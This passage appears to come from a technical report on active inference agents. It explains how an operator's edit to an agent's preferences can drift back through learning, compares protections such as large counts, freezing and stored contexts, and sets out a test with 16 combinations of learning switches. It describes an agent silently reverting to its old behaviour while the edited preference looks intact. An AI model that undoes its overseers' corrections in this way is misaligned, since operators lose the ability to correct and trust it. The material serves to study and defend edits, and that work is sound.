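The same study found agents in the kind of trap that the gate creates. Some agents chose actions only by how well the expected observations matched their preferences, and placed no value on information. After 4,000 steps of learning, 36% of them could not climb the gradient at all, and extending the learning to 10,000 steps made no difference. One of the failed agents had learned the false belief that tumbling was more likely than running to keep it facing up the gradient. It tumbled continually, so it never gathered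 the data that would have corrected this belief. Tschantz and colleagues call this a "bad bootstrap". None of the agents that also sought information, or that acted at random, failed in this way.

An operator could easily miss such a problem when checking how well the agent predicts what happens next. The agents that followed only their preferences had the least accurate models overall, but they predicted the results of their own actions best, because they had practised those actions. A log of prediction errors from before an edit therefore mostly reflects the agent's accuracy on its old routine.

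Pruning a learned model could make the old behaviour harder to change. Tschantz and colleagues tested which parts of each model the agent could do without, and most often removed the effects of running down the gradient and of tumbling while facing up it, which are irrelevant to climbing. An agent with reversed preferences would need those parts. It could never relearn them if someone had deleted them by setting their counts to zero and the software added only to counts above zero, as SPM does for preferences.

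### How the form of the old preference affects the data

How much an agent knows about alternatives also depends on how its designer wrote the original goal. In experiments on the three-by-three grid, Torresan and colleagues compared four ways of writing the same goal, to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. Six of the 256 four-move sequences available to the agents led there. The researchers trained 10 agents on each version of the goal for 200 episodes of five time steps each.

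A "hard" preference put almost all the probability on one square, while a "soft" preference spread it over several squares according to their distance from the target. Some agents also had goal shaping, a separate intermediate goal for each time step.

| Preference | With goal shaping | Final goal only |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Every agent succeeded from episode 8 onwards | On the goal square for 14.2% of time steps |
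| Soft | Some agents still failed in several episodes after episode 17 | On the goal square for 15% of time steps |

The percentages in the last column look low because the highest possible figure is 20%. Even the shortest route reaches the goal only on the last of the five time steps. The agents without goal shaping succeeded in roughly 71% and 75% of episodes.

The agents with goal shaping were more successful but learned less about the grid, partly because they settled on one route, which began with a move to the right. An agent that repeats one route gathers data on only four of the 36 combinations of square and action, while one that uses all six shortest routes covers 12. If an operator then moved the goal to the bottom left corner, the agents with goal shaping would have little experience of the downward moves they now needed.

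Torresan and colleagues suggest that agents without goal shaping might cope better with a blocked path because they have learned more routes. The experiments included neither a blocked path nor a changed goal. The suggestion seems reasonable for a new goal near the old routes, but all six routes use only moves right and down, so an agent that had to go left or up would have to rely on whatever it had learned from early mistakes.

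The experiment also produced a fall in performance that an operator could mistake for drift. At around episode 50, the success rate of agents without goal shaping dropped sharply, then quickly recovered, although their preferences were fixed throughout. This again happened because risk can be lower when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose C gives the goal square 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01 at every time step. An agent that knows the way expects to spend three steps on squares with a probability of 0.01 before it arrives, for a total risk of 13.9. An unfamiliar sequence of moves that could leave it anywhere on the grid has a total risk of only 7.6, so it scores better than the sequence that is certain to reach the goal.

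Other parts of the agents' calculation partly offset this effect, and goal shaping with hard preferences removed it, because the familiar route then matched C at every step. Torresan and colleagues regard the effect as a hidden incentive to explore. It can lead an edited agent to try an unfamiliar route to the new goal, or to abandon a route that already works.

### Why exploration may not repair the model

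Hodson, Bassett and colleagues (2023) explain in *Planning to Learn* that the novelty term in expected free energy often favours places the agent has rarely sampled. The agent has rarely sampled the right-hand branch, so we might expect the novelty term to send it back to the gate.

However, novelty shrinks as counts accumulate, as in the example script by Smith and colleagues. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* explains that this is because the formula uses the inverses of the counts. When the agent is sure which state it will be in, and that state has two possible results, the script's formula reduces to

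novelty = 1 / (2 × total count)

The result depends only on how much data the agent has, not on whether the data are still correct. If the agent applies the same formula to B, its five trips to the gate give a novelty of 0.1. This is smaller than the 0.8 gap in risk at p = 0.2, so the agent still favours H. A novelty of 0.1 lowers the threshold for p only from 0.345 to about 0.326. Novelty would close the gap if the total count were about 0.6, which is less data than one trip provides.

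Exploration works much better in agents that start with almost no data. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) simulated a rat choosing between a safe arm of a maze, which always held a small reward, and a risky arm, which held a large reward or nothing. The rat had to learn how often the risky arm held the large reward. Its counts for that arm's two outcomes started at 0.25 each, and the learning rate (η) was 0.5.

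The rat mostly chose the risky arm at first, to learn about it. When that arm gave a reward half the time, the rat learned this in about 10 trials and switched to the safe arm. When it gave a reward 75% of the time, the rat kept choosing it. By the formula above, the novelty bonus in this task starts at 1 and falls to about 0.09 after 10 visits to the risky arm. The bonus is large enough at first to compete with the rat's preferences, but it fades within a few trials.

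Schwartenbeck and colleagues then removed the novelty term while the risky arm still paid off 75% of the time. A rat with a high policy precision, about 8, never learned that the risky arm was better. A rat with a precision of about 1/8 learned this by sometimes choosing that arm at random, but it developed only a weak preference for it. An experienced agent whose novelty term has shrunk to almost nothing is in much the same position. If its precision is also high, it may never discover that someone has mended the gate.

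Exploration can still correct an agent's wrong belief if enough novelty remains. When Tschantz and colleagues gave one of their failed models to an agent that valued information, the agent kept tumbling for about 900 steps. The novelty of tumbling gradually wore off while the novelty of running stayed the same, until running scored better. The agent then ran and quickly learned that running worked. The junction agent cannot recover this way, because it has already turned left so often that turning left has almost no novelty to lose. The 0.1 of novelty remaining on the right is too small by itself to change its choice.

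Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, prove a condition under which exploration is sufficient. In their version of active inference, a curiosity coefficient multiplies the expected information gain, and the agent subtracts an expected cost. At every step there must be at least one action for which

curiosity × expected information gain ≥ expected cost

The proof also assumes that the agent's initial uncertainty is finite and that the actions it takes can distinguish its hypotheses by their costs. The agent's belief in wrong hypotheses then shrinks towards zero. If curiosity is too low, the agent may keep choosing low-cost actions that teach it nothing.

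The junction agent falls far short of this standard. If the loss for an outcome is −ln C, turning right has an expected loss of 3.7 and an information gain of a little under 0.1. The guarantee would require a curiosity of about 40, whereas ordinary expected free energy uses 1. Turning left gives no information about the gate, since every hypothesis predicts the same result there. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent below the threshold might still learn by luck. Li and colleagues also warn that their guarantees can weaken when the environment changes, and mending the gate is such a change.

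The conflict between novelty and preference disappears if the agent explores before it has a goal. In *Supervised structure learning* (2023), an agent that moved balls around had very little data about some of its possible moves. It filled in the gaps in its transition model by exploring for 256 time steps, concentrating on the moves it was least sure about. The researchers gave it target arrangements to reach only after it had done this. An edit to a working agent reverses this order, because the agent learned its model while already pursuing a goal.

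Better planning might also lead a junction agent to test the gate. An agent that plans one trip at a time ignores the main benefit of testing, which is that it could reach G on every later trip. Hodson and colleagues built a planner that considers how future observations would change the agent's model. It outperformed the other methods they tested in a simulated search for food and other resources whose availability changed. They did not test it on an agent with edited preferences. The planner could also count the later trips only if its plans extended that far.

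### When a preferred state changes its meaning

The likelihood model (A) can undo a correction in a different way, depending on what C covers. If C covers observations, it refers to H and G directly, so learning can change where the agent expects to find G but not which observation it prefers.

Errors in A can still discourage the agent from turning right. Suppose it is certain of reaching the right-hand end, but has learned that this end shows G with probability p and is otherwise empty, which the agent counts as failure. Because the uncertainty is now in A instead of B, the agent adds ambiguity to the risk, and it favours turning right only if p exceeds 0.488, instead of 0.345. With a forecast of 0.4, an agent whose uncertainty is in B would therefore turn right, while an agent with the same C but uncertainty in A would not.

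If C covers hidden states, learning A can change which outcome the agent expects in the preferred state. Suppose the operator tells the agent to prefer state 1, for which A holds counts of 9 for G and 1 for H. The agent expects G there 90% of the time. It then attributes 40 observations of H to state 1, which changes the counts to 9 and 41, so it now expects H there 82% of the time. The agent still prefers state 1 as strongly as before, and an operator who read only C would see that the edit was still in place.

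This change hardly affects the agent's planning. When preferences cover states, risk compares the states the agent expects with the states it prefers, without using A. Only the ambiguity changes, rising from 0.33 to 0.69 as H and G become equally likely in state 1, then falling to 0.47 as H becomes more likely than G.

The meaning shifts in this way only if the agent observes H while believing it is in state 1. Ordinary inference makes this unlikely. Suppose H appears 90% of the time in state 2 and 10% of the time in state 1, and the agent starts out thinking the two states are equally likely. When it observes H, it gives state 1 a probability of 10%, so only a tenth of the new count goes to state 1. This protection can fail in two main ways.

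One way to reach the counts of 9 and 41 is through a change in the world. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that turning right leads to state 1, and someone replaces G with H at that end. When the agent first sees H, it remains 92% sure of its location, so nearly the whole count goes to state 1. Reaching 9 and 41 takes a little over 40 trips. The edit has failed if the operator wanted the agent to find G, but not if they wanted it to visit the right-hand end.

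The other is more dangerous because the agent can return to its old behaviour while believing it has succeeded. The survey *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) points out that basic versions of active inference for robots bias the agent's belief about its current state towards its desired state, so the robot's belief about where it is will be wrong until it reaches its target.

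Suppose the junction agent has this bias, so its preference makes it start every inference with a belief of 0.9 in state 1. It keeps turning left out of habit and observes H. It then considers the two states equally likely, so half of that observation's count goes to state 1. This makes H slightly more compatible with state 1, so more of the next count goes there. After 12 observations, the agent expects H more often than G in state 1, and after about 48, the counts for state 1 are 9 for G and 41 for H. The agent stays at the left-hand end and strongly believes that it is in the state the operator chose.

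The survey suggests that including the agent's actions in the model it uses for inference could solve the problem. An agent that knows it turned left and where left leads has a strong reason not to believe it is in state 1. Agents that use C only for planning don't have the bias. Large counts also slow any change in meaning. If A held counts of 900 and 100 for state 1, it would take 4,000 misattributed observations of H to have the same effect as 40 did before.

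In the grid experiments by Torresan and colleagues, preferences covered states, but A was known and fixed, so the meaning of each square could not change. The hidden states in Pepper's network also kept their meaning because the network was frozen. If someone edited preferences over those hidden states and then resumed training the network, the unnamed states could come to represent different things while their preference values stayed the same. The operator would find this much harder to notice than a change from G to H.

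## Ways to protect an edited preference and what each costs

An operator can make an edited preference harder to change by slowing the agent's learning or switching off parts of it. These protections also limit what the agent can learn afterwards, which is a problem if the edit was a mistake.

No published study appears to have tested these protections on an edited active inference agent, so their effects on the junction agent are calculated. The measured drawbacks come from continual learning, the study of how neural networks learn one task after another. Researchers in that field describe a trade-off between stability (keeping what the network already knows) and plasticity (being able to learn something new). *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reports that neither making networks larger nor changing how strongly they adapt their internal features removed this trade-off.

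### Very large counts

The simplest protection is a large total count (K). If an edit sets the counts to 1,000 for H and 9,000 for G, the agent would have to observe H 8,000 times in a row before the two counts were equal, compared with 80 times if the edit sets them to 10 and 90. Lowering the learning rate (η) for preferences slows drift in the same way.

Large counts can't save an edit that starts below its tipping point, and they help much less if the agent forgets. They also slow later corrections that rely on evidence. If the operator should have left H alone, repairing the mistake by showing the agent H would take the same 8,000 observations, though overwriting the counts takes one step however large they are. Large counts also slow changes to preferences the operator had no opinion about. When the agent starts to encounter a new outcome, it needs about 11 observations to give that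 outcome a tenth of the preference distribution (C) if K is 100, and about 1,100 if K is 10,000.

Neural networks have a similar method, called elastic weight consolidation. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained a network on one task and then penalised changes to its weights while it learned the next:

loss = loss on the new task + Σ (s/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_i)²

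Here θ_i is the current value of a weight and θ*_i is its value after the old task. F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and s sets the overall strength of the protection. Papers usually write s as λ, but that λ is unrelated to the forgetting rate. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task.

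The method comes from Bayes' rule and treats what the network learned from the old task as its prior for the new one. Preference counts work the same way. With two outcomes, K counts resist a small change in C as strongly as this penalty does when s = K. The penalty is an approximation because it replaces the true distribution over the weights with a bell curve, which the counts don't need to do.

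Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. When they protected all weights equally, the network kept much of the first task but couldn't learn the second properly. With the weighted penalty, it learned both. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in sequence. Without protection, the agents' total score stayed below 1, where 10 meant at least human level at every game. Protected agents learned several games, but scored less than ten separate networks would have. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and also found much less forgetting, with slightly slower learning of new tasks.

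Some later results for elastic weight consolidation are less encouraging. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained a language model on four tasks in turn. With ordinary training, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points. Elastic weight consolidation reduced that loss only to 16.4 points at a strength of 100 and 15.5 at 5,000, though it didn't lower the model's final average accuracy.

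The right strength is also hard to find. Ramakrishnan, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-User Adaptation for sEMG Gesture Recognition via Continual Learning*, trained networks to recognise hand gestures from muscle signals. At strengths much above 30, the networks seemed to remember well only because they had stopped learning. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning* (2025), raising the strength from 0.1 to 10 cut forgetting from 10.4% to 6.9% when each task covered related kinds of fact. When the researchers divided the facts at random, the same change raised forgetting from 2.9% to 5.1%. An operator with a count table can choose more easily, because K is a number of observations.

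*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) identifies a flaw in the original formula. When a network is confident and correct, its error signal is close to zero, so the formula rates the weights responsible as unimportant. In one series of tasks that combined images and text, the network lost 91% of what it had gained on the second task. A corrected formula reduced this to 27%, with almost the same accuracy on new tasks. The flaw could matter for an agent that stores its preferences in a network, because a strong edit would make the network confident, and the original formula would then protect the edit poorly. Preference counts don't have this flaw, since they don't shrink as a preference gets stronger.

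### Repeating the correction

Instead of writing one large total, the operator can have the software add a few more of the operator's counts after every observation. Suppose the target for G is 0.9, so 90% of the added counts go to G and 10% to H, and the agent observes only H. With η = 1 and a added counts per observation, the probability of G settles at

0.9a / (a + 1)

Holding G at 0.8 therefore takes 8 operator counts for each observation. More generally, if the target is m₀, a fraction f of observations are of G, and the operator wants to keep G above t, then

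a = η(t − f) / (m₀ − t)

When the agent observes only H, holding G at 0.5 takes 1.25 added counts per observation, and holding it at 0.89 takes 89. These rates follow from the earlier formula for K, with the counts added over time instead of all at once, so the operator doesn't need to know in advance how long the edit must last. The method also works when the agent forgets, because the added counts and the agent's observations fade at the same rate.

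Adding only 4 counts per observation, all for G, would hold the preference for G at 0.8. But if the agent then observed only G, that preference would rise towards 1. With 8 counts per observation in the target proportions, it would instead settle at 0.91.

Replay, the equivalent method in neural networks, mixes old training examples with new ones. In the gesture experiments, replay limited forgetting to between 1.8 and 5.8 percentage points, compared with 16.2 to 28.5 for elastic weight consolidation, but it needed about 20 megabytes of stored signals. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a language model can generate the old data itself, although it must still be large enough to learn without forgetting.

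Drawing the extra preference counts from the agent's current C would reinforce any drift in C, so the software has to draw them from a stored copy of the operator's target.

While the repetition continues, experience cannot push G below the chosen level, even if there is a good reason for it to fall. The counts also accumulate. If K starts at 100 and the agent observes H 1,000 times, the total reaches 9,100. After the operator stops, the agent will learn new preferences about as slowly as it would after a very large edit.

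Repeating the edit protects the preference (C), but the agent may not act on it. Suppose the junction agent has a fixed habit prior (E) of 0.9 for turning left and a policy precision (γ) of 1. Holding G at 0.8 takes about 5 operator counts per trip, and the agent still turns right on only 31% of trips.

### Freezing or barring single outcomes

The operator can also have the software skip the update for particular outcomes. Freezing the count for H protects the edit, because observations of H then add nothing and G's lead can only grow. It doesn't help to freeze only G's count, since after a swap to 10 for H and 90 for G, H still draws level after 80 observations of H.

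If the agent can observe a third outcome, X, freezing the counts for H and G isn't enough to protect the edited preference. Suppose the counts are 10 for H, 80 for G and 10 for X, and the agent observes X 100 times. The total doubles, so normalisation (dividing each count by the total) lowers the probability of G from 0.8 to 0.4, although its count hasn't changed. The agent still prefers G to H by 8 to 1, but now prefers X to both.

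To fix the probability itself, the software has to keep G at 0.8 and divide the remaining 0.2 among the other outcomes according to their counts. The agent can then learn preferences among those outcomes, but can never give any of them more than 0.2.

Normalisation has a similar effect in language models. Han, Song and Park (*A Deafening Silence*, 2026) trained models on Korean text and studied what they forgot. A language model's word probabilities also have to add up to 1, so training on Korean text pushes down the probabilities of words that rarely appear in it. The training algorithm then turns many tiny pushes into full-sized changes.

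Han and colleagues froze different groups of parameters in turn. Freezing the least active of the parameters that score each possible word reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% in five settings, without reducing what the models learned. Freezing more active parameters elsewhere in the network reduced new learning by 9% to 41%. Count tables have no training algorithm that enlarges small changes, but the comparison suggests that freezing interferes little with new learning when that learning doesn't depend on the frozen numbers.

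A stricter option is to set H's count to zero. SPM's routine adds only to counts above zero, so learning can never raise H's count. In software without that rule, the first observation of H makes the count positive again.

Zeros can also make an agent too cautious. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a plan with any chance of H would have infinite risk. Programs can avoid this by adding a tiny constant. Suppose the constant gives H a log-preference of −16, while C assigns a probability of 0.9 to G and 0.1 to staying at the junction. If a right turn ends in H 20% of the time, its risk is 2.8, compared with 2.3 for staying put. The agent would then favour staying put over a trip that usually succeeds.

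### Freezing all of C

Freezing the whole preference distribution prevents all drift that works by changing C. In SPM, the operator would do this by supplying a fixed C and no learned counts in the field c. In other software, the operator would remove the preference update. The operator also has to turn off any forgetting that applies to preferences, because a rule that returns the counts to their starting values can reverse an edit even when η is zero.

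An agent with fixed preferences can't form preferences that nobody specified, but it can still learn about its surroundings. When the goal moved in the frozen lake environment, an agent with fixed preferences recovered after one episode.

However, freezing C can't prevent the rest of the agent from bringing back the old behaviour. Edited language models have a similar problem. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) changed individual facts in several models and then trained the models on other tasks. In one case, the proportion of successful edits fell from 93% to 50%. Training only the layers that didn't hold the edits erased more of them than training every layer did.

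Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that freezing layers could protect an edit. They edited an early layer of a 48-layer model and later trained only the layers after the fortieth. The model then retained the edited facts as well as it retained facts from its original training.

These results may be compatible, because Wen and Zhang froze most of the network, whereas Cheng and colleagues left all the unedited layers free to change. If this difference explains the results, freezing only the part of the network that stores an edit gives weak protection when the rest keeps learning. But the two studies also used different editing methods and training tasks, so this is only a plausible explanation.

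### Freezing the rest of the agent

The operator can go further and freeze the likelihood model (A), the transition model (B) or the habit prior (E). In the older version of pymdp, the update functions for A and B accept a list of the sensors or parts of the hidden state to include, so an operator can freeze one array while still updating the others.

**Likelihood model.** Freezing A stops a preferred state from changing its meaning, which is useful when C covers hidden states. But the agent can then no longer adjust to a failing sensor. Suppose A says that a sensor gives one reading 90% of the time and another 10%, but the sensor has deteriorated and now gives each reading half the time. The extra surprise per observation is

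0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats

where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. If A could learn from initial counts of 9 and 1, this cost would fall to about 0.003 nats after 100 observations split evenly between the two readings. A frozen A also makes the agent overconfident. If the sensor used to separate two equally likely states with 90% accuracy, two matching readings make the agent 99% sure of its state, although the readings now carry no information.

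**Transition model.** The agent needs to practise reaching the new goal before the operator freezes B. If the operator freezes B immediately after the edit, the agent will go on believing that a repaired gate is stuck, and may never try to reach G. Freezing B after this practice would prevent a run of bad luck from discouraging the agent, but would also prevent it from noticing if the gate really broke.

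**Habit prior.** An operator who freezes E should first remove the old habit. If C is frozen at 0.9 for G, γ = 1 and the habit is frozen at 0.9 for turning left, the agent turns right half the time forever. If the habit can learn, starting from counts of 90 for left and 10 for right, it becomes neutral after about 140 trips and then increasingly favours G. So once C is frozen, it is better to let an old habit learn than to freeze it.

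Experiments with neural networks suggest that broad freezing can impair learning. Pandey also tested low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. It reduced average forgetting from 19.9 to 0.6 percentage points, but it also lowered final average accuracy from 64.5% to 59.5% because the model learned the tasks less well to begin with. Partial freezing did little to reduce forgetting until Pandey froze more than about 95% of the parameters, when forgetting dropped sharply.

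*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff when models learn new facts. Less forgetting came with less new learning, whichever parts the researchers froze. In *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026), the researchers could adjust how much of each task the network protected. Reducing the protected share from nearly 100% to 74% raised the network's plasticity score from 0.94 to 0.98, but also raised forgetting from 0.02 to 0.09.

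These results seem to contradict Han and colleagues, who found a group of parameters that could be frozen without any drawback. Their models may have hardly needed those parameters to learn Korean. An edited agent likewise has little need to change C while it learns how the world works, but it must change B if the new goal requires unfamiliar actions.

### Storing the correction as a context

Another approach is to leave the old preferences in place and store the corrected ones separately. The agent then has one preference vector for each context and weights each vector according to its belief about the current context.

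Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, provide a working model of this kind by simulating a self-driving car that has to decide whether to cross into the right-hand lane. The model includes two contexts, whether the road markings allow crossing and whether there is an emergency. The car has a mild preference for reaching the right-hand lane in normal conditions and a much stronger one in an emergency. In both cases, it prefers not to be honked at.

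Constant and colleagues ran the model in seven conditions, each with ten decisions. With a solid line and no siren, the car moved up to the decision point and stayed in its lane. When a siren sounded, it crossed the line even though other drivers honked. Without a siren, the model had low confidence in its choice of policy because its beliefs about the context were still uncertain. Constant and colleagues consider this useful, since an agent that was certain of the context couldn't adjust when the situation changed.

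They show that an agent can switch between stored preferences, but not that a stored correction survives learning, because they did not design their model to learn from experience. They suggest that an agent could learn such preferences from how often people behave in certain ways. Each stored preference could then drift again unless the operator froze it.

At the junction, the old context could assign 0.9 to H and 0.1 to G, and the corrected context could assign 0.1 to H and 0.9 to G. If the correction proves wrong, switching back to the old context is enough to restore the old preferences. This is safer than recovering them from memory or an old file.

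The danger is that the agent may make that change itself. Suppose it assigns 99% probability to the corrected context, but its designer has specified that H is nine times as likely in the old context. After the agent observes H twice, that probability falls to 55%, and after a third time, to 12%. If the agent then averages expected free energy over the two contexts, with γ = 1, it turns right only 16% of the time. Both preference vectors are unchanged, so an operator who checked only those would find nothing wrong.

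An operator can prevent this by linking the context to a signal that the agent's actions can't affect, such as a setting that only the operator can change. The agent's ordinary observations should not count as evidence about that context. If the operator also freezes the corrected vector, this method protects the edit as strongly as freezing C does and keeps the old preferences available. The method doesn't remove old habits or repair the agent's model of the world.

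Kirkpatrick and colleagues used a related method to recognise which Atari game their agent was playing. For each game, the program kept a separate table of Dirichlet counts describing the pixels on the screen. Over a short period it updated every table, then kept the changes only in the table that best fitted the pixels and restored the others. Applied to preferences, this method would stop observations in the old context from weakening the corrected vector. But if the program chose the wrong context, it would update the corrected vector with observations that belonged to another context.

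Separate storage also takes space. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues note in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) that networks with a separate output section for each task grow in proportion to the number of tasks. The extra space is trivial for a short preference vector unless corrections can apply in any combination, in which case ten independent on-or-off contexts would require 1,024 vectors.

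In a network, the benefits can easily justify the extra space. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) describes a method that adds new capacity and freezes the old. The enlarged models learned new tasks at least as well as models trained the ordinary way, and kept almost all their earlier knowledge. On a harder mathematics task, however, a version that let some of the old weights change did better than the frozen one.

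### How far the neural-network results apply

The basic trade-off also applies outside neural networks. Meinert and colleagues cite work by Anand and Precup on reinforcement learners that store their estimates in a simple table. Such a learner has to overwrite old estimates to follow current conditions, and if it keeps the old estimates, it becomes less accurate on the current task. An agent with one set of preference counts faces the same trade-off.

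The sizes of the effects measured in neural networks do not apply to preference counts. A network can lose an old skill while learning an unrelated one because both depend on the same weights. Each preference count belongs to one outcome, and the outcomes affect one another only through normalisation. Low-rank adaptation lowered a language model's accuracy by 5 percentage points, but that is no reason to expect the same loss from freezing C.

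Repair is also much easier in a count table. When Han and colleagues corrected the affected word parameters after training, they recovered less than 5% of what the models had forgotten. But an operator can completely restore a saved set of preference counts, although doing so won't undo what A, B and E have learned in the meantime.

The network results are more relevant to agents that store preferences or perform inference in a neural network. *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes adding elastic weight consolidation to a network trained to perform Bayesian inference, so elastic weight consolidation could in principle protect part of such an agent. But these studies mostly measure whether a network can still perform an old task, which doesn't show whether a preference has survived, because an agent can stop preferring G while keeping every skill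 it needs to reach it.

### Should experience be able to override the operator?

Sajid and colleagues built Pepper for cases where nobody can specify a goal in advance, but they acknowledge that learned preferences can conflict with objective goals, and give kleptomania as an example. Meinert and colleagues argue more generally for adaptation. They think a stable agent can still change, and should be able to revise what new evidence has shown to be wrong.

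Letting preferences adapt could undo a mistaken edit, but not reliably, because the counting rule doesn't factor in whether an outcome was good. Learning may strengthen the mistake if the operator wrongly chose G and the agent reaches G easily, and it may remove a correct edit if H is unavoidable. A rule that also learns from reward, like that of Paul and colleagues, could do better, provided the reward reflects what people want.

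It is more reliable for someone to notice the mistake and overwrite it. None of the protections prevents this, but the operator must also remove the protection. Suppose the operator changes the counts back to 90 for H and 10 for G while the software is still adding 8 counts per observation in favour of G. Even if the agent observes only H, G's count will equal H's again after about 15 observations.

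The choice depends mainly on whether the operator will still be able to reach the agent. If so, freezing C seems the best default. The software can keep counting outcomes in a separate record that the agent doesn't use for planning, so the operator can see how circumstances have changed and decide whether to respond.

If the operator may lose contact with the agent, as with a remote robot, some adaptation may be safer. Meinert and colleagues describe a reinforcement learner that adds a slow-changing estimate to a fast one that fades. Preferences could work similarly, with permanent counts from the operator and temporary counts from experience. With η = 1 and a forgetting rate (λ) of 0.01, the temporary counts can never total more than 100. If the permanent counts give G 0.9 and total more than 125, H can never overtake G. With a smaller total, a long enough run of H can reverse the edit,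 so the operator can decide in advance whether to allow that.

| Protection | Drift in C | Old habits | Errors in A or B | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large counts | Slower | Can outweigh a learned habit, but only delays the effect of a fixed one | Not addressed | Slower learning of all preferences |
| Repeated operator counts | Limited to a chosen level | Can still control behaviour | Not addressed | Experience can't override the edit, and the total keeps growing |
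| Reserved probability for G | None for G | Can still control behaviour | Not addressed | A limit on every other preference |
| Zero count for H | H can't return, if the software skips zeros | Can still control behaviour | Not addressed | Excessive caution about any chance of H |
| Freezing all of C | None | A fixed habit persists, while a learned one comes to favour G | Not addressed | No new preferences |
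| Freezing A, B or E as well | None | Removed only if the operator resets E first | Prevents new errors but preserves old ones | Poor adaptation to changes in the world |
| Separate context | None if the operator controls the context and freezes its vector | Can still control behaviour | Not addressed | More storage, and a return to old preferences if the agent misreads the context |

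## Testing whether a correction has held

An operator can test an edit by applying it to copies of the agent, letting the copies keep learning in simulation, and checking whether the old preference or behaviour returns. The figures below for the junction agent come from calculation, and the closest published experiments are on language models.

### Running the test

The simulated world should have at least three outcomes. With only H and G, any loss of preference for G is a gain for H, so the test can't show whether the agent has returned to its old goal or just stopped favouring the new one. The junction with the gate is suitable because turning left leads to H, and turning right leads to G or, if the gate sticks, to failure.

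1. Train the agent, with all its learning switched on, until it prefers H. Give H a few extra counts at the start, since an agent that begins with equal counts may come to prefer something else. Let the gate stick on most trips, so that the agent also forms a habit of turning left and learns that turning right usually fails.
2. Check that the preference is stable. H's share in the preference distribution (C) should change by less than 0.01 while the total count doubles. A quiet spell of fixed length proves little, because each observation moves C less as the total grows.
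3. Repair the gate and save the agent with all its counts.
4. Make three sets of copies. Edit one set and let it keep learning, edit another and switch its learning off, and leave the third unedited but learning. Write the unedited agents' own numbers back into them with the same code, so that any side effect of the writing appears in every set.
5. Run all the copies on the same random seeds.
6. Run the edited agents again with learning of the preference counts (c), the likelihood model (A), the transition model (B) and the habit prior (E) switched on and off separately. This makes 16 combinations, including the two already run.

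The edited agents that don't learn show what the edit does by itself. If they fail to seek G, the edit never had the intended effect on behaviour, so later learning did not cause the failure. The unedited agents show what would have happened without the edit. If they also start going to G, the repaired gate may be the reason.

An edit that sometimes fails can still hold in every run if the test uses only a few random seeds. If an edit holds in all 20 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 100 runs, the limit is 3%. If every run starts from the same saved agent, the result applies only to the edit to that agent. To test an editing method in general, the operator has to train a new agent for each seed.

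### Setting it up in pymdp

Since pymdp has no built-in learning for C or E, its users first need to check whether their project has added update rules for them, and write the rules if it hasn't. The rule for preferences keeps a separate table of counts, adds η to the count for each observed outcome, and writes the logarithm of each outcome's share of the total count into C.

pymdp's simulation loop, rollout(), has no step for updating preferences. The library's *Using rollout() for compiled active inference loops* recommends writing the loop by hand when it needs custom steps like this. If preferences change only between episodes, the operator can instead call rollout() once per episode and update the preferences (C) between calls. Each episode has to start from the agent returned by the previous call.

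Matching the seeds is easy in the current version. The loop derives a separate random key for every step, so two copies still receive the same random numbers at step 500 even if they have acted differently since step 10. The copies also need identical environment settings and starting conditions, and the environment must have no other source of randomness. The grid tutorial in pymdp gives five groups of 20 agents the same keys in every block. According to the tutorial, learning A and B together from flat starting counts will not generally work, so all 16 versions should start from the trained agent's counts.

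An operator who edits many copies of an agent at once should read the new values back from every copy. The code for nine parallel agents in pymdp's *T-Maze Demo* sets the starting location for only the first, and an edit written the same way would leave the other eight uncorrected.

### What the 16 combinations can show

Switching off learning freezes a part at its trained value. It doesn't remove what the agent learned before the edit. Suppose the agent has habit counts of 90 for left and 10 for right, and the operator swaps its preference counts to 10 for H and 90 for G. Policy precision (γ) is 1, and to keep the example simple, A and B are correct and frozen and the gate always opens. After 1,000 trips, the four remaining combinations look like this:

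| Preference counts (c) | Habit prior (E) | G's share in C | Chance of turning right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Frozen | 0.9 | 50% |
| Frozen | Learning | 0.9 | About 98% |
| Learning | Frozen | About 0.14 | About 2% |
| Learning | Learning | High in about half the runs, low in the others | High in about half the runs, low in the others |

The agent does best when it learns its habits but not its preferences. If the habits (E) are frozen and only the preference counts (c) keep learning, the edit reverses. Freezing c as well prevents this, so the operator can trace the reversal to the preference counts. But those counts learn from the H that the frozen habit keeps producing, so resetting E would also have prevented the reversal.

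When both learn, the average across runs is again about 50%, the same as when neither does, but most runs have by then settled firmly on one side or the other. The average doesn't show this difference, so the operator should plot each run separately.

Some reversals happen only when causes combine. If c is frozen, a pessimistic forecast for the gate may only delay the correction. If the agent is also learning c, it may lose its preference for G before it finds out that the gate works.

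### Three measures

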